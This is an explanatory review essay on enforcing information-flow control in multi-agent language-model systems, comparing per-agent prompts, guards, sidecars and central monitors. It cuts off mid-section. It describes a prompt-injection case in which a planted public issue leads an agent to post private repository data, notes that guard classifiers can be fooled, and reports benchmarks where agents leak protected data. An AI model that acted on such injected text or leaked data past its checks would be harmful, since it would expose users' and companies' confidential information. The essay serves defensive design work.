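# Where to enforce information-flow policies in systems of several AI agents: in each agent or in a shared layer

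## Agents, labels and monitors: the concepts needed

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that governs where data may go after a program has read it. Access control decides who may open a file, while information-flow control also tracks the file's contents into copies, summaries and messages, and keeps them from people who could not have opened the file themselves. The idea dates from the 1970s, and in recent years researchers have applied it to software agents built on large language models. Such agents increasingly work in groups. Designers can put the rules against leaks inside each agent, in its instructions and its own judgement, or in a shared layer outside the agents that tracks data as it passes from one to the next.

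### Agents and the messages between them

An agent here is a language model that can call tools, keep memory and send messages to carry out a task. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe agents as hybrids of traditional software and AI models. A tool is a function the agent uses to read or change its surroundings, for instance by searching a database or sending an email.

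As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the model receives a description of the available tools and then either writes an answer or outputs a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding application decides whether to execute the request. If it does, it appends the result to the conversation history and queries the model again with the whole history, until the model produces a final answer. Anything the agent has read can therefore influence its next request, but ordinary software can always intervene before the application executes that request.

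In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task. Often an orchestrator, which may itself be an agent, assigns the parts and collects the results. An inter-agent message is text that one agent produces and another adds to its history. The receiving agent gets this text without the rules that applied to it in the sending agent, unless the system has a mechanism for passing them on.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, show the consequence with an invented case. A company's research and development (R&D) department is working on a secret project, "Titan", under a non-disclosure agreement. The department's agent fixes a concurrency bug in the Titan module and notes this in an internal log. A marketing agent told to keep customers informed receives the log, drafts a worldwide customer email about recent improvements, and mentions the Titan fix, which makes the codename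 public. Both agents did their jobs. The marketing agent's general knowledge suggests that bug fixes are good news, and nothing available to it marks "Titan" as a restricted name, because that fact exists only in R&D's private records.

A *source* is a place where sensitive or untrustworthy data enters the system, and a *sink* is a place where that data could do harm. Here R&D's log is the source and the customer email is the sink. *Confidentiality* concerns who may learn the data, and *integrity* concerns how far anyone may trust it. The two vary independently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a corporate database returns confidential, trusted information, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted information.

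A path from source to sink is not necessarily a breach. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) notes that in conventional programs, the analysis can report a flow, but an analyst has to judge whether it matters for security. A bug fix in an unclassified product could take the same route as the Titan entry and do no harm. To tell harmful flows from harmless ones automatically, the system needs a record of what may be done with each piece of data.

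### Labels and how they combine

That record is the label, and the standard account of it is Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Denning addressed a gap in the access controls of the time, which checked each direct access to a file but not the paths that several permitted accesses create together. Someone barred from reading a file can still get its contents by cooperating with a person who is allowed to read it.

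In her model every object (a file, a program variable, even a user) has a security class, which later authors usually call a label. A flow relation, written A → B, holds when information labelled A may move to a place labelled B. A combining operator, now commonly written ⊔, gives the label of anything computed from inputs labelled A and B. A value computed from a₁, …, aₙ may then go into an object b only if

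label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) → label(b).

Denning argued that the meaning of "flow" leaves little freedom in choosing these two ingredients. The relation must be reflexive, since data may always stay where it is. It must also be transitive, meaning that A → B and B → C together imply A → C, because otherwise two permitted flows could add up to a forbidden one. If information may flow both ways between two labels, one of them is redundant. These conditions partially order the labels from less to more restrictive.

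The combining operator must be the *least upper bound* in this order, also called the join. The joined label is at least as restrictive as each input, so both inputs may flow to it, but it may still flow anywhere that both inputs could. If the set of labels is finite and includes a lowest label for harmless constants, the labels form a lattice.

Because the flow relation is transitive, any sequence of operations respects it if each operation does. In the Titan case, every step seemed fine but the outcome was not. The marketing agent's step seemed fine only because the log entry had arrived without its label. Denning's result applies to steps that have been checked against the labels of all their inputs, so its value for a chain of agents depends on the labels staying with the data from the first agent to the last.

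The simplest lattice is an ordered list of levels, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. The join of two levels is the higher one. Denning also describes labels that are sets of properties, such as medical and financial. The join of two such labels is their union, so a document that combines medical and financial records may go only to places marked for both.

Work on agents often uses sets of permitted readers, and these run the other way. A shorter list of readers is a stricter label, so A → B holds when every reader in B is also in A, and the join is the intersection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on the company's prototypes, has a small example. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales, and its readers are {Alex, Priya}. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales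 but has no authority to see them yet, and its readers are {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Only Alex was allowed to read both inputs, so only Alex may read anything derived from them. Before the agent sends a reply, the software checks that every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. Marco is not, so the agent cannot send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, its readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the join would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply.

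The label does not depend on the wording of the reply. If the agent wrote a draft after reading both emails, the draft would get the label {Alex} even if it told Marco only that the meeting has moved to Tuesday. This makes the check hard to evade by rephrasing, but the check will also block some harmless messages.

Integrity labels work the same way with sets of possible *writers*, except that the join is the union, because anyone who could have altered one input could have influenced the result. In the two-valued version, data is trusted or untrusted, and a mixture of the two is untrusted. Costa and colleagues attach a confidentiality label and an integrity label to each piece of data and join each kind of label separately.

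In the Titan example, suppose R&D's log entry has a label that limits its readers to employees. An email drafted from that entry and from public product pages inherits the limit, so the system stops it from going to customers. This assumes that the label stays attached when the model rewrites the text, which is a separate problem.

### Taint tracking and the wider discipline

Taint tracking is lighter than full information-flow control and more widely used. *ConTExT* (2019), a paper on processor security, gives the usual definition, in which any value that depends on data from a tainted source is tainted, and a policy sets how taint enters and spreads as the program runs. The method can be conservative, tainting values that did not come from a tainted source.

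Taint tracking misses flows that pass through a decision, as in Denning's one-line program "if a = 0 then b := 0". Suppose b starts at 1. Anyone who looks at b afterwards can tell whether a was zero, although no instruction copied a into b. Even if the assignment did not run, b is still 1, which shows that a was not zero. Denning calls such flows *implicit* and calls direct transfers of data *explicit*. Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, in *We are Family*, use this difference to separate the two techniques, with tainting tracking only data flows and full information-flow control tracking control flows as well. The guarantee that corresponds to tainting, that no secret leaks through an explicit flow, is called explicit secrecy, a term from *Explicit Secrecy* by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues.

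Agents have implicit flows too. An outsider who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may infer something about what the agent has read, even if no call contains a confidential word. Costa and colleagues accept this gap. They argue that closing it would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool that might write to a public place once it had called one that might read a secret, and few useful tasks would still be possible.

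Evidence from ordinary software gives the compromise some support. In the JavaScript study, taint tracking alone was enough to detect all the integrity vulnerabilities and all the vulnerabilities in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. It was not enough for browser fingerprinting and history sniffing, where a page gets information about its visitor purely through implicit flows. It's unclear how well these results carry over to agents. A programmer wrote the branches of those programs in advance, whereas an agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read, so implicit flows could well matter more.

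### The reference monitor

A label has no effect until some component compares it with a policy and can stop the action. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classic specification of such a component, which it calls a reference monitor. The study was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A reference monitor checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it.

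- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

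Anderson showed how demanding this is with a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its monitor. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have helped, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

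His monitor checks access but not flow, which it can also check if it compares the label on the data with the label on the destination. In an agent, the natural place for this comparison is between a tool call and its execution. At that point, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, check the label of the context in which the model produced the call and the label of each argument.

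### Hijacked agents and well-meaning ones

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model will process, so that the model follows them instead of the user's instructions. The planted text may be in the user's input (direct injection) or in a web page, document or email that the agent retrieves (indirect injection).

Microsoft describes a demonstration of the indirect kind, in which an attacker opens an issue (a public request or bug report) in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both reads the issue, fetches the private material and posts it as a public comment. This agent has been hijacked, unlike the agents in Alex's inbox and the Titan case, where nobody is trying to steal anything.

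Older security thinking focused mostly on the attacker. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson reported that accidental disclosure was apparently rarer on shared computers than with paper documents, and that security staff generally did not see it as a total disaster because whoever saw the material was probably benign. That reassurance depends on who receives the material, and is much weaker when the recipients are all of a company's customers.

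The two kinds of leak also need different checks. An integrity rule allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it was made in a trusted context. This stops the repository attack, because the attacker's issue is untrusted, but it does not stop the Titan leak if the company treats messages from its own departments as trusted. A confidentiality rule allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. This would stop both leaks, although a hijacked agent could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

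How a designer combines the rules therefore matters. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues allow the call if *either* rule is satisfied. As Costa and colleagues explain, the reasoning is that one can assume a breach of confidentiality was intentional if a trusted context produced it. This is sensible when a user has told an agent to share a document, but it seems wrong for Titan. With R&D's log marked as trusted, the marketing agent's email would satisfy the integrity rule and go out with the codename in it, although nobody had decided to release the codename.

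## What can be central and what can be local

To stop the Titan email, someone has to write a rule against sending restricted names to customers. Something has to record that the log entry is restricted, compare that record with the rule when the marketing agent tries to send the email, and block it. These jobs can be done in different places, so calling a design "centralised" explains little unless it is clear which jobs are central.

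### Four questions

Each job answers a separate question.

- Who writes the policy? It could be a security team for the whole company, each department for its own data, or the developer of each agent.
- Who holds the labels and facts? These include the label on R&D's log entry, the fact that Titan is under a non-disclosure agreement, and the record of which later texts derive from the entry.
- Who decides? Some component compares the label with the policy at the moment of the action and returns a verdict.
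- Who stops the action? For the Titan email, this would be a component between the agent and the mail server that can refuse to pass the message on.

Network security already has terms for this division. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for networks that don't trust a request merely because of where it comes from. It calls the component that decides whether to allow an action the *policy decision point*, and the component that stops disallowed actions the *policy enforcement point*.

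Suppose an employee's laptop requests access to the human resources database. Software on the laptop passes the request to the decision point, which has two parts. The policy engine grants or denies the request, and the policy administrator carries out that decision by sending commands to the enforcement point. If the request is granted, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database, and can close it later. The administrator's commands travel over a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries application traffic.

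Rose and colleagues treat rules and facts as inputs to the policy engine, including access policies, identity records, the condition of the device and reports of current attacks. In an older standard for writing access rules, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), a policy administration point supplies the rules and a policy information point supplies facts about the requester, the resource and the environment.

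Rose and colleagues describe these as logical components, so one system may do the jobs of several components, and several systems may share the job of one. Even the enforcement point may be split between the laptop and the gateway. A company could therefore have one decision point and thousands of enforcement points.

Zero trust fits agents imperfectly because it mainly controls access rather than flow. Rose and colleagues call the area beyond the enforcement point an implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint. The Titan log entry was in such a zone once the marketing agent had received it. In a multi-agent system, the information point also has to hold labels that change as text moves, and every sink needs an enforcement point.

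### A central registry with a guard for each agent

Within one design, some parts can be central and others local. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, a guard that the ride-hailing company Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. Each agent has a "functional boundary", which consists of an allowlist of things it is meant to do and a blocklist of things it must refuse. Medical advice, for instance, is outside the boundary of a ride-booking assistant. The guard checks the user's message before it reaches the agent and the agent's final response before it reaches the user. The guard is a language model that reads the relevant lists and outputs one token, either allow or block.

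Policy writing is partly central and partly local. The teams that build the agents maintain their own lists in a central registry, while a shared blocklist of common attacks applies to every agent, so a pattern added to it once takes effect everywhere. One classifier model serves many agents, but each decision uses only the lists for the agent concerned. Blocking happens separately at each agent's input and output.

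Pal and colleagues tested the guard on messages to four fictional assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. Some of the harder cases were requests that would be acceptable for one assistant but were sent to another. A general-purpose judge given only a description of the agent caught 57.3% of the out-of-scope messages. With a refined allowlist for each agent, the guard caught 93.5% and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. A blocklist alone caught only 14.5% of the out-of-scope messages. Adding a blocklist to the allowlist cut the share of offending messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages blocked to 8.2%.

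In this test, then, the agent-specific part of the policy accounted for most of the guard's performance. The test probably overstates how well the guard works, since the benchmark's labels come from the same allowlists that the guard reads. Pal and colleagues report that in live use the guard wrongly blocks under 1% of interactions and wrongly allows under 2%. In load tests on one accelerator, 90% of calls took at most about 61 milliseconds, excluding network and application overhead.

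None of this would have stopped the Titan leak. The guard checks one user message or one final response at a time. It does not inspect tool calls or other intermediate steps, and the marketing agent's email would leave through a tool call. Even if the guard did inspect it, the email would probably pass, because that agent's job is to tell customers about improvements. The registry records what each agent may do, but it is not a shared record of labels, so it doesn't show where a piece of text came from. Pal and colleagues designed the system to stop outside users from misusing an agent, and it seems well suited to that.

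### The arrangements compared

Other designs divide the jobs differently. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) includes a guard that attaches to a single agent's software and inspects its inputs, tool calls and responses. Wu and Gong give each agent a sidecar, a small proxy that intercepts everything the agent sends and receives, and the sidecars query one another.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) also uses sidecars, but models the system on network control. A central control plane sets the rules and sends them to the sidecars. An agent cannot reach any tool, service or other agent without explicit permission. The paper presents a reference design but no measurements.

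| Arrangement | Who writes the policy | Who holds the labels and facts | Who decides | Who stops the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text in each agent's prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | The agent, in its prompt and history | The agent's own model | Nobody outside the agent |
| Guard model attached to one agent | The owner of the application | The guard, for that agent's events only | The guard | Software around that agent |
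| Central policy registry with a guard for each agent | Agent teams, plus a shared blocklist | The registry holds policies; nobody holds labels on data | A shared classifier, using one agent's lists at a time | The check on each agent's input and output |
| Sidecars that query one another | Each department, for its own data | Each department, with labels attached to messages | The acting agent's sidecar, after asking the source's sidecar | The acting agent's sidecar |
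| One monitor on the message path | Usually one authority | The monitor | The monitor | The monitor, for whatever passes through it |
| Controls in the network | A central control plane | The control plane sends labels to the sidecars, which gather the context | The sidecar beside each agent | The same sidecar, on the agent's route out |

Only the safety text leaves the decision to the agent's own model. The other arrangements make the decision outside the model, but they differ in whether the next agent's check receives the label. Neither a guard attached to one agent nor Persona Guardrail passes the label on. Sidecars that query one another share label information, but no single component decides for all the agents. A single monitor on the message path can share the labels and make all the decisions.

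A designer can therefore put enforcement outside the agents without sharing labels, or combine outside enforcement with shared labels without a central decider. Labels can also be shared without outside enforcement. For example, a company could attach a label to every message and tell its agents to respect it, much as people add confidentiality notices to their emails.

The arrangements can also be combined. A sidecar can't stop an action that bypasses it, even if its policy decisions are correct. Wu and Gong rely on network controls to prevent a malicious agent from communicating without going through its sidecar.

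### Three hard cases

Suppose one monitor intercepts every message and tool call in the company but keeps a separate history for each agent and checks each agent only against its own. Deciding and stopping are both central. Yet when the log entry passes from R&D to marketing, the monitor enters it in marketing's history as new text without a label. It then has no record connecting the email to R&D, so the email goes out. To prevent this, the monitor has to join the sender's label with the label already in the receiver's history whenever a message passes, which doesn't require moving any component.

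In the opposite case, every agent's software contains an identical guard, and all the guards read and write one store of labels. No central component makes decisions, but marketing's guard can look up the log entry, find R&D's restriction and block the email, which the single monitor failed to do. The guards form a shared layer because they work together through the store, provided that they are outside the agents' control. Code around the tool calls can meet that condition. A guard that the agent could edit or switch off would fail Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof, and a paragraph in the prompt would still be only safety text, even with the information from the store. R&D's guard must also write its label before marketing's guard checks the store.

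Instructing an orchestrator agent to check its workers is per-agent enforcement, because it depends on one agent's judgement, even though every worker reports to the orchestrator and it can refuse to pass a result on. The orchestrator is a language model that reads what the workers write, so a prompt injection in a web page could reach it through a worker's report. If the workers have their own tools, they can also exchange data with the outside world without going through the orchestrator.

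Tran and colleagues object to relying on an agent to block its own leaks, because the agent would then be enforcing the policy on itself. This objection applies fully to anything the orchestrator sends. Kachuee and colleagues assume a trusted orchestration layer, but they appear to mean the software that carries messages and lets guards intercept them, not an orchestrator agent.

The difference between an orchestrator and a guard is partly one of degree, because many guards are also language models. Persona Guardrail's classifier can only output allow or block, so an attacker gains much less by fooling it than by hijacking an agent with tools. A cleverly worded message could still make the classifier give the wrong verdict. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their sidecars have a similar weakness, because an attacker may manipulate the context the agent supplies to get a forbidden flow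 approved.

### The ambiguity in "centralised"

Tran and colleagues use "centralized" in several senses. They advocate "centralized control with distributed enforcement" and cite SANE as a precedent, an earlier design for company networks in which a logically centralised server makes all the access decisions. In their own design, the control plane writes and distributes policies but takes no part in decisions at run time. They also call the gateway inside each sidecar a "centralized enforcement point", although every agent has one. It is central only in that all of that agent's external actions pass through it.

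The problem is more serious in Wu and Gong because it affects their conclusion. Their design is distributed, but their abstract ends by saying that multi-agent security benefits from a "centralized enforcement layer operating above individual agents", which a reader could easily take as a recommendation for one monitor. In their design, each department keeps its own records. Before an agent acts, its sidecar asks the source department's sidecar whether the action is allowed, and gets only a yes or no. One of their design requirements is that no department should have to expose its records to a central authority. They define a global graph that combines all the records, but only as a theoretical device, and the system never fully builds it.

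Later they describe their architecture as maintaining a "unified, cross-domain world model". This is compatible with the earlier description only if "unified" refers to what the sidecars can do together, rather than to a model stored in one place.

Wu and Gong also give a proof sketch that supports the view that a central component is unnecessary. If every relevant constraint is in at least one department's records, and the labels reach the sidecar that needs them, then the sidecars detect every violation that a central system with all the records would detect. These conditions are hard to meet when a rule concerns a combination of facts, such as two harmless fields that together identify a person, because each department may hold only half of what the rule needs.

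Wu and Gong's experiments with agents that know only their own department's rules are evidence about whether agents can be left to police themselves. They support enforcing policies above the agents, but not necessarily in a single component, because they do not compare one central monitor with several cooperating ones. Wu and Gong list a single central interceptor, with access to some of the departments' merged records, among the baselines for their main test, but their main results table has no row for it.

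## The argument against leaving enforcement to each agent

The case for moving enforcement out of the agents has two premises. The first is that an agent that makes mistakes or can be manipulated cannot reliably block its own leaks. The second is that even an agent that works perfectly may not know the facts that make an action a violation. These premises come from different papers that address different threats, and they support different conclusions.

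### The reliability premise

Some developers put privacy rules in an agent's prompt, and others train the model to follow them. Tran and colleagues argue that neither approach can give strong guarantees, because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run and prompt injection can change it.

Variation between runs is the weaker reason, because in Tran and colleagues' design the part of the sidecar that judges context may also use a language model, so its verdicts could vary too. Manipulation is more serious because one attack can defeat both the agent's judgement and its safeguard. In Microsoft's repository example, the agent reads the attacker's issue before it decides what to post. If its only safeguard is a paragraph in its prompt, the agent may follow the attacker's text instead. With a separate check, the attacker has to get past two components, and code that only compares labels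 doesn't interpret the attacker's text at all.

Tran and colleagues support the premise with a principle from network design, the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out in *End-to-end Arguments in System Design* (1984). People often summarise it as "keep the network dumb". Tran and colleagues read it more narrowly, as saying that a function belongs at the endpoints if only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. They then apply it to agents:

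1. The function is to stop data from leaving an agent when the policy forbids it.
2. The endpoint for this function is the agent itself.
3. An attacker may manipulate the agent, and a manipulated agent will not reliably stop its own leaks.
4. The endpoint therefore cannot perform the function completely, so the end-to-end argument gives no reason to leave it there.
5. A control outside the agent observes every outbound flow and can do the whole job.

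The first four steps seem right, but the fifth is too strong. Tran and colleagues give the example of medical details that are appropriate in a health application but not in a message to a restaurant-booking service. A simple rule about destinations can keep an agent from contacting unapproved services, but it can't stop the agent from sending an approved service too much information. To prevent that, the outside control needs information about the task and what the user wants, and some of this comes from the agent, which an attacker may have manipulated.

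So the outside control isn't enough on its own either, because it is weaker when the decision depends on the purpose of a disclosure. It is strongest when the decision depends only on things the agent can't alter, such as the recipient's address and a label that other software attached to the data.

### Whether better training would be enough

Models differ a lot in how much they leak, so developers might hope to solve the problem through training. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) compared four models on 485 scenarios with no attacker. In each scenario, one agent legitimately holds a protected value, such as an account number, and the test is whether the value reaches agents that have no right to it. In teams of four to ten, agents built on GPT-5-mini passed the value to an unauthorised newcomer in 57% to 66% of scenarios, depending on how the team was organised.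 The range for Gemini-3.7-Flash was 9% to 12%.

The choice of model therefore made a five- to sevenfold difference. But the Gemini agents still leaked some kinds of information much more often than others. In a seven-agent hierarchy, they forwarded structured identifiers such as social security numbers and phone numbers in at most 3.7% of cases, but confidential strategy in 27.6%, internal notes in 36.4% and criminal history in 63.6%. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution against treating this as a general property of models. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn from public text that social security numbers are private, whereas whether a strategy note is confidential depends on the company.

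An agent can recognise sensitive data and still leak it. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite work by Wang and colleagues in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but leaked it in roughly a third of interactions.

Low leak rates in ordinary use are also weak evidence of safety under attack, because an attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works. Better training would leave fewer leaks for an outside check to catch, which is valuable because any check will miss some. Training would replace the check only if the model also resisted deliberate manipulation and had the facts it needed.

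### The missing-facts premise

Wu and Gong call leaks like the Titan email *context-fragmented violations*. In their model, each agent Aᵢ has a private record Gᵢ of its department's information, such as projects, documents and permissions. By default, no agent can read another's record. G_Global is the union of all the records. A sequence of actions S = ⟨a₁, …, aₘ⟩ is a context-fragmented violation if it meets two conditions.

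- Every action passes a check against the record of the agent that takes it: Verify(aₖ, Gᵢ) = ALLOW.
- The sequence as a whole fails a check against all the records together: Verify(S, G_Global) = BLOCK.

The Titan email passes against marketing's record, which contains nothing about a non-disclosure agreement. It fails once R&D's record is added.

Wu and Gong prove that no check using only the acting agent's record can reliably detect such a violation. They do so by constructing two cases that the check cannot tell apart.

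1. Take any context-fragmented violation S, and let aₖ be the step that agent Aᵢ takes. By definition, this step passes against Gᵢ.
2. Now imagine a harmless sequence S′ that looks exactly the same to Aᵢ. For example, suppose the Titan agreement has expired and R&D's record reflects this. Marketing has the same record as before, receives the same log entry and drafts the same email.
3. A check that uses only Gᵢ has the same input in both cases, so it cannot distinguish S from S′.
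4. If it allows the email, it misses the violation in S. If it blocks the email, it stops a legitimate message in S′.

Adding randomness doesn't help. A check that blocks the email with probability *p* does so in both cases, so it misses the violation with probability 1 − *p* and blocks the harmless email with probability *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1. A more capable model doesn't help either, because the fact that separates the two cases isn't in its input.

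The second step of the proof has a gap, because Wu and Gong assume that every violation has a harmless twin, a case that looks the same in the local record but breaks no policy. This is reasonable if the local check is as good as it can be. If no possible fact about R&D could make the email harmless, marketing's own record would be enough to block it, and the email would not meet the definition. The theorem therefore follows mostly from the definition, and shows only that a check can't use a fact it doesn't have.

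The theorem also doesn't show how common the harmless twins are. If nearly every unfamiliar codename in an internal log is secret, an agent that never repeats one to customers will usually be right.

### Missing information and the location of the check

A check that has only marketing's record fails in the way the proof describes wherever it runs, including in a proxy outside the agent. If marketing's agent has R&D's restriction in its prompt, the proof no longer applies to it.

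Wu and Gong's own argument that cooperating sidecars can match a central system supports this objection. Under its assumptions, whenever the combined records forbid an action, at least one department's record forbids it on its own, as R&D's does for the Titan email. R&D's answer therefore has to reach the point where the email leaves. A query between proxies could do this, but so could a shared database or a line in marketing's prompt.

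Giving every agent every restriction is plausible at a small scale. The six departments in Wu and Gong's benchmark have 259 restrictions between them, 23 of them held by marketing, and a current model could easily read the full list. But the list itself reveals secrets. Marketing's agent would have to know that Titan is a confidential project, and anyone who hijacked the agent could extract that fact. The agent would also have to match each restriction to text that other agents may have reworded. Finally, it would have to obey the restrictions, so the reliability premise applies again.

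The reliability premise supports putting the check outside the agent, even when there is only one agent and nothing to share. The missing-facts premise supports sharing labels and restrictions, wherever the check runs. Together they support running checks outside the agents and giving those checks access to information from other departments. Neither premise requires one central component to make all the decisions.

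The two papers also cover different threats. Wu and Gong assume that no attacker has compromised an agent and treat prompt injection as a separate problem, while Tran and colleagues focus mainly on agents that an attacker can manipulate. Someone who cites both papers for one design should check that the design handles both situations.

### Eight models without the other departments' rules

Wu and Gong also tested how often agents break rules they haven't been told about. Their benchmark, PhantomEcosystem, has 17 agents in seven domains and 200 workflows, of which 160 lead to a violation if the agent goes ahead and 40 are legitimate. Each agent's prompt describes only the policies that someone in its position would know. For instance, the human resources agent is told that salaries are confidential, but the engineering agent isn't told about any human resources or finance policies. The task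 prompts ask the agents to carry out the work, and the data their tools return has no policy information attached.

All eight models committed violations, at rates ranging from 13.8% of the risky cases for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. Wu and Gong attribute the differences more to safety tuning than to capability, because GPT-5.4 had a much higher violation rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

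The study measures ignorance more than disobedience, because an agent that proceeded was usually following its instructions as far as it knew them. Agents that declined had guessed that something might be wrong. Wu and Gong note that cautious models complete fewer tasks, but they don't report how often each model declined the 40 legitimate cases. Without that number, it's hard to tell good judgement from a general reluctance to act.

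Some cases may also have been easier than the theorem suggests. The legitimate cases differ from the risky ones in their audience or scope, which the agent can often see. The benchmark's external destinations include a "leaked_pastebin" and a "competitor_job_board". If the agents saw those names, they could have become suspicious without seeing another department's records.

The violation rates Wu and Gong report for the nine attack categories also don't add up to their headline rates. For Opus 4.6, the category rates imply three violations among 20 side-channel cases, two among 20 multi-hop cases, one among 20 aggregation cases and none elsewhere. That makes 6 out of 160, or about 4%, whereas the headline rate of 13.8% would be 22 cases. The table below repeats the calculation for every model. Some categories have no rate for the GPT-5.4 models, so the last column gives the highest possible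 total, which counts every case in those categories as a violation.

| Model | Headline violation rate | Rate implied by the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | at most 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | at most 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | at most 85% |

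These calculations assume that each rate covers all the cases in its category. That may not be true, since a few of the rates don't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 20. Still, the implied rate is below the headline rate for all eight models. For Opus 4.6, the breakdown by difficulty fits the headline rate better, with 3.8% of easy cases, 16.0% of medium cases and 28.6% of hard cases ending in a violation. The paper appears to have only one version, from April 2026, and it doesn't explain the difference.

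It seems safe to conclude that every model committed some violations and that the GPT-5.4 models committed far more than Opus 4.6. The exact rates and part of the ranking are doubtful, since GPT-4.1 is well above Sonnet 4.6 in one column and slightly below it in the other. Developers have since released newer models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

In side-channel cases, agents combine harmless-looking data in a way that reveals something sensitive. These are only an eighth of the risky cases, but they account for about half of the violations by the five models with complete category figures. This fits the missing-facts premise, since no single department's policy covers the combination. Wu and Gong also say that violations by the best models almost disappear when data stays within one domain. That would be stronger evidence, but they give no separate figures for it.

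### Leaks inside the system

A company that checks only what its agents send to users will miss much of what they send to one another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

To measure this, El Yagoubi and colleagues built 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task needs three. Experts in each domain decided which fields were necessary. Any other field counts as leaked if it appears in a channel, even if it is paraphrased or only another agent in the same system receives it. The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

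| Channel | Runs with a leak, one agent | Runs with a leak, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output but increased total exposure. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output did not. That figure is a share of all runs, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that an output-only audit would miss. Such an audit would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere.

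Messages between agents leaked information in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with a strong one, so attacks made little difference. The leaks came mostly from ordinary delegation, in which one agent gives another the full background to a task.

The definition of a leak is strict enough to count a diagnosis sent to a clinic's own scheduling agent, even if nobody outside the clinic sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues justify this with privacy laws that limit unnecessary sharing even within an organisation. Such a message is a step on the path from source to sink, and the data may never reach a harmful sink. The 68.8% figure therefore shows how often unneeded data moves within the system, and is much weaker evidence of how often it gets out.

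The tests of defences are more direct evidence on whether agents can police themselves. On a smaller set of scenarios without attacks, privacy instructions in the prompt cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 19%, but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final output cut leaks there to 1% and had no effect on leaks through the internal channels. In a separate test with 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues placed an interceptor between the agents to mask unneeded fields in messages and memory. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

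This result supports the reliability premise less strongly than it seems to, because the interceptor and the agent differed in the information they had as well as in location. The interceptor had the list of permitted fields for each scenario, which a general privacy instruction wouldn't contain. An agent with the same list might also have done better. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give the agent and the interceptor the same information.

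The absolute rates also depend heavily on the scenarios chosen. In the smaller set, final outputs leaked more than internal channels before any defence, the reverse of the main result. In another sample, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases across four agent frameworks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap between these rates and 68.8% to attacks in the main data, but this can't be right if the rate in the main data is 69.3% without attacks.

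The models are also old, all from 2024. But in the main data, every model leaked more in messages than in final outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaked the least of the five, had a leak rate of 28.1% in messages and 3.3% in final outputs.

### Eight frameworks with the same model

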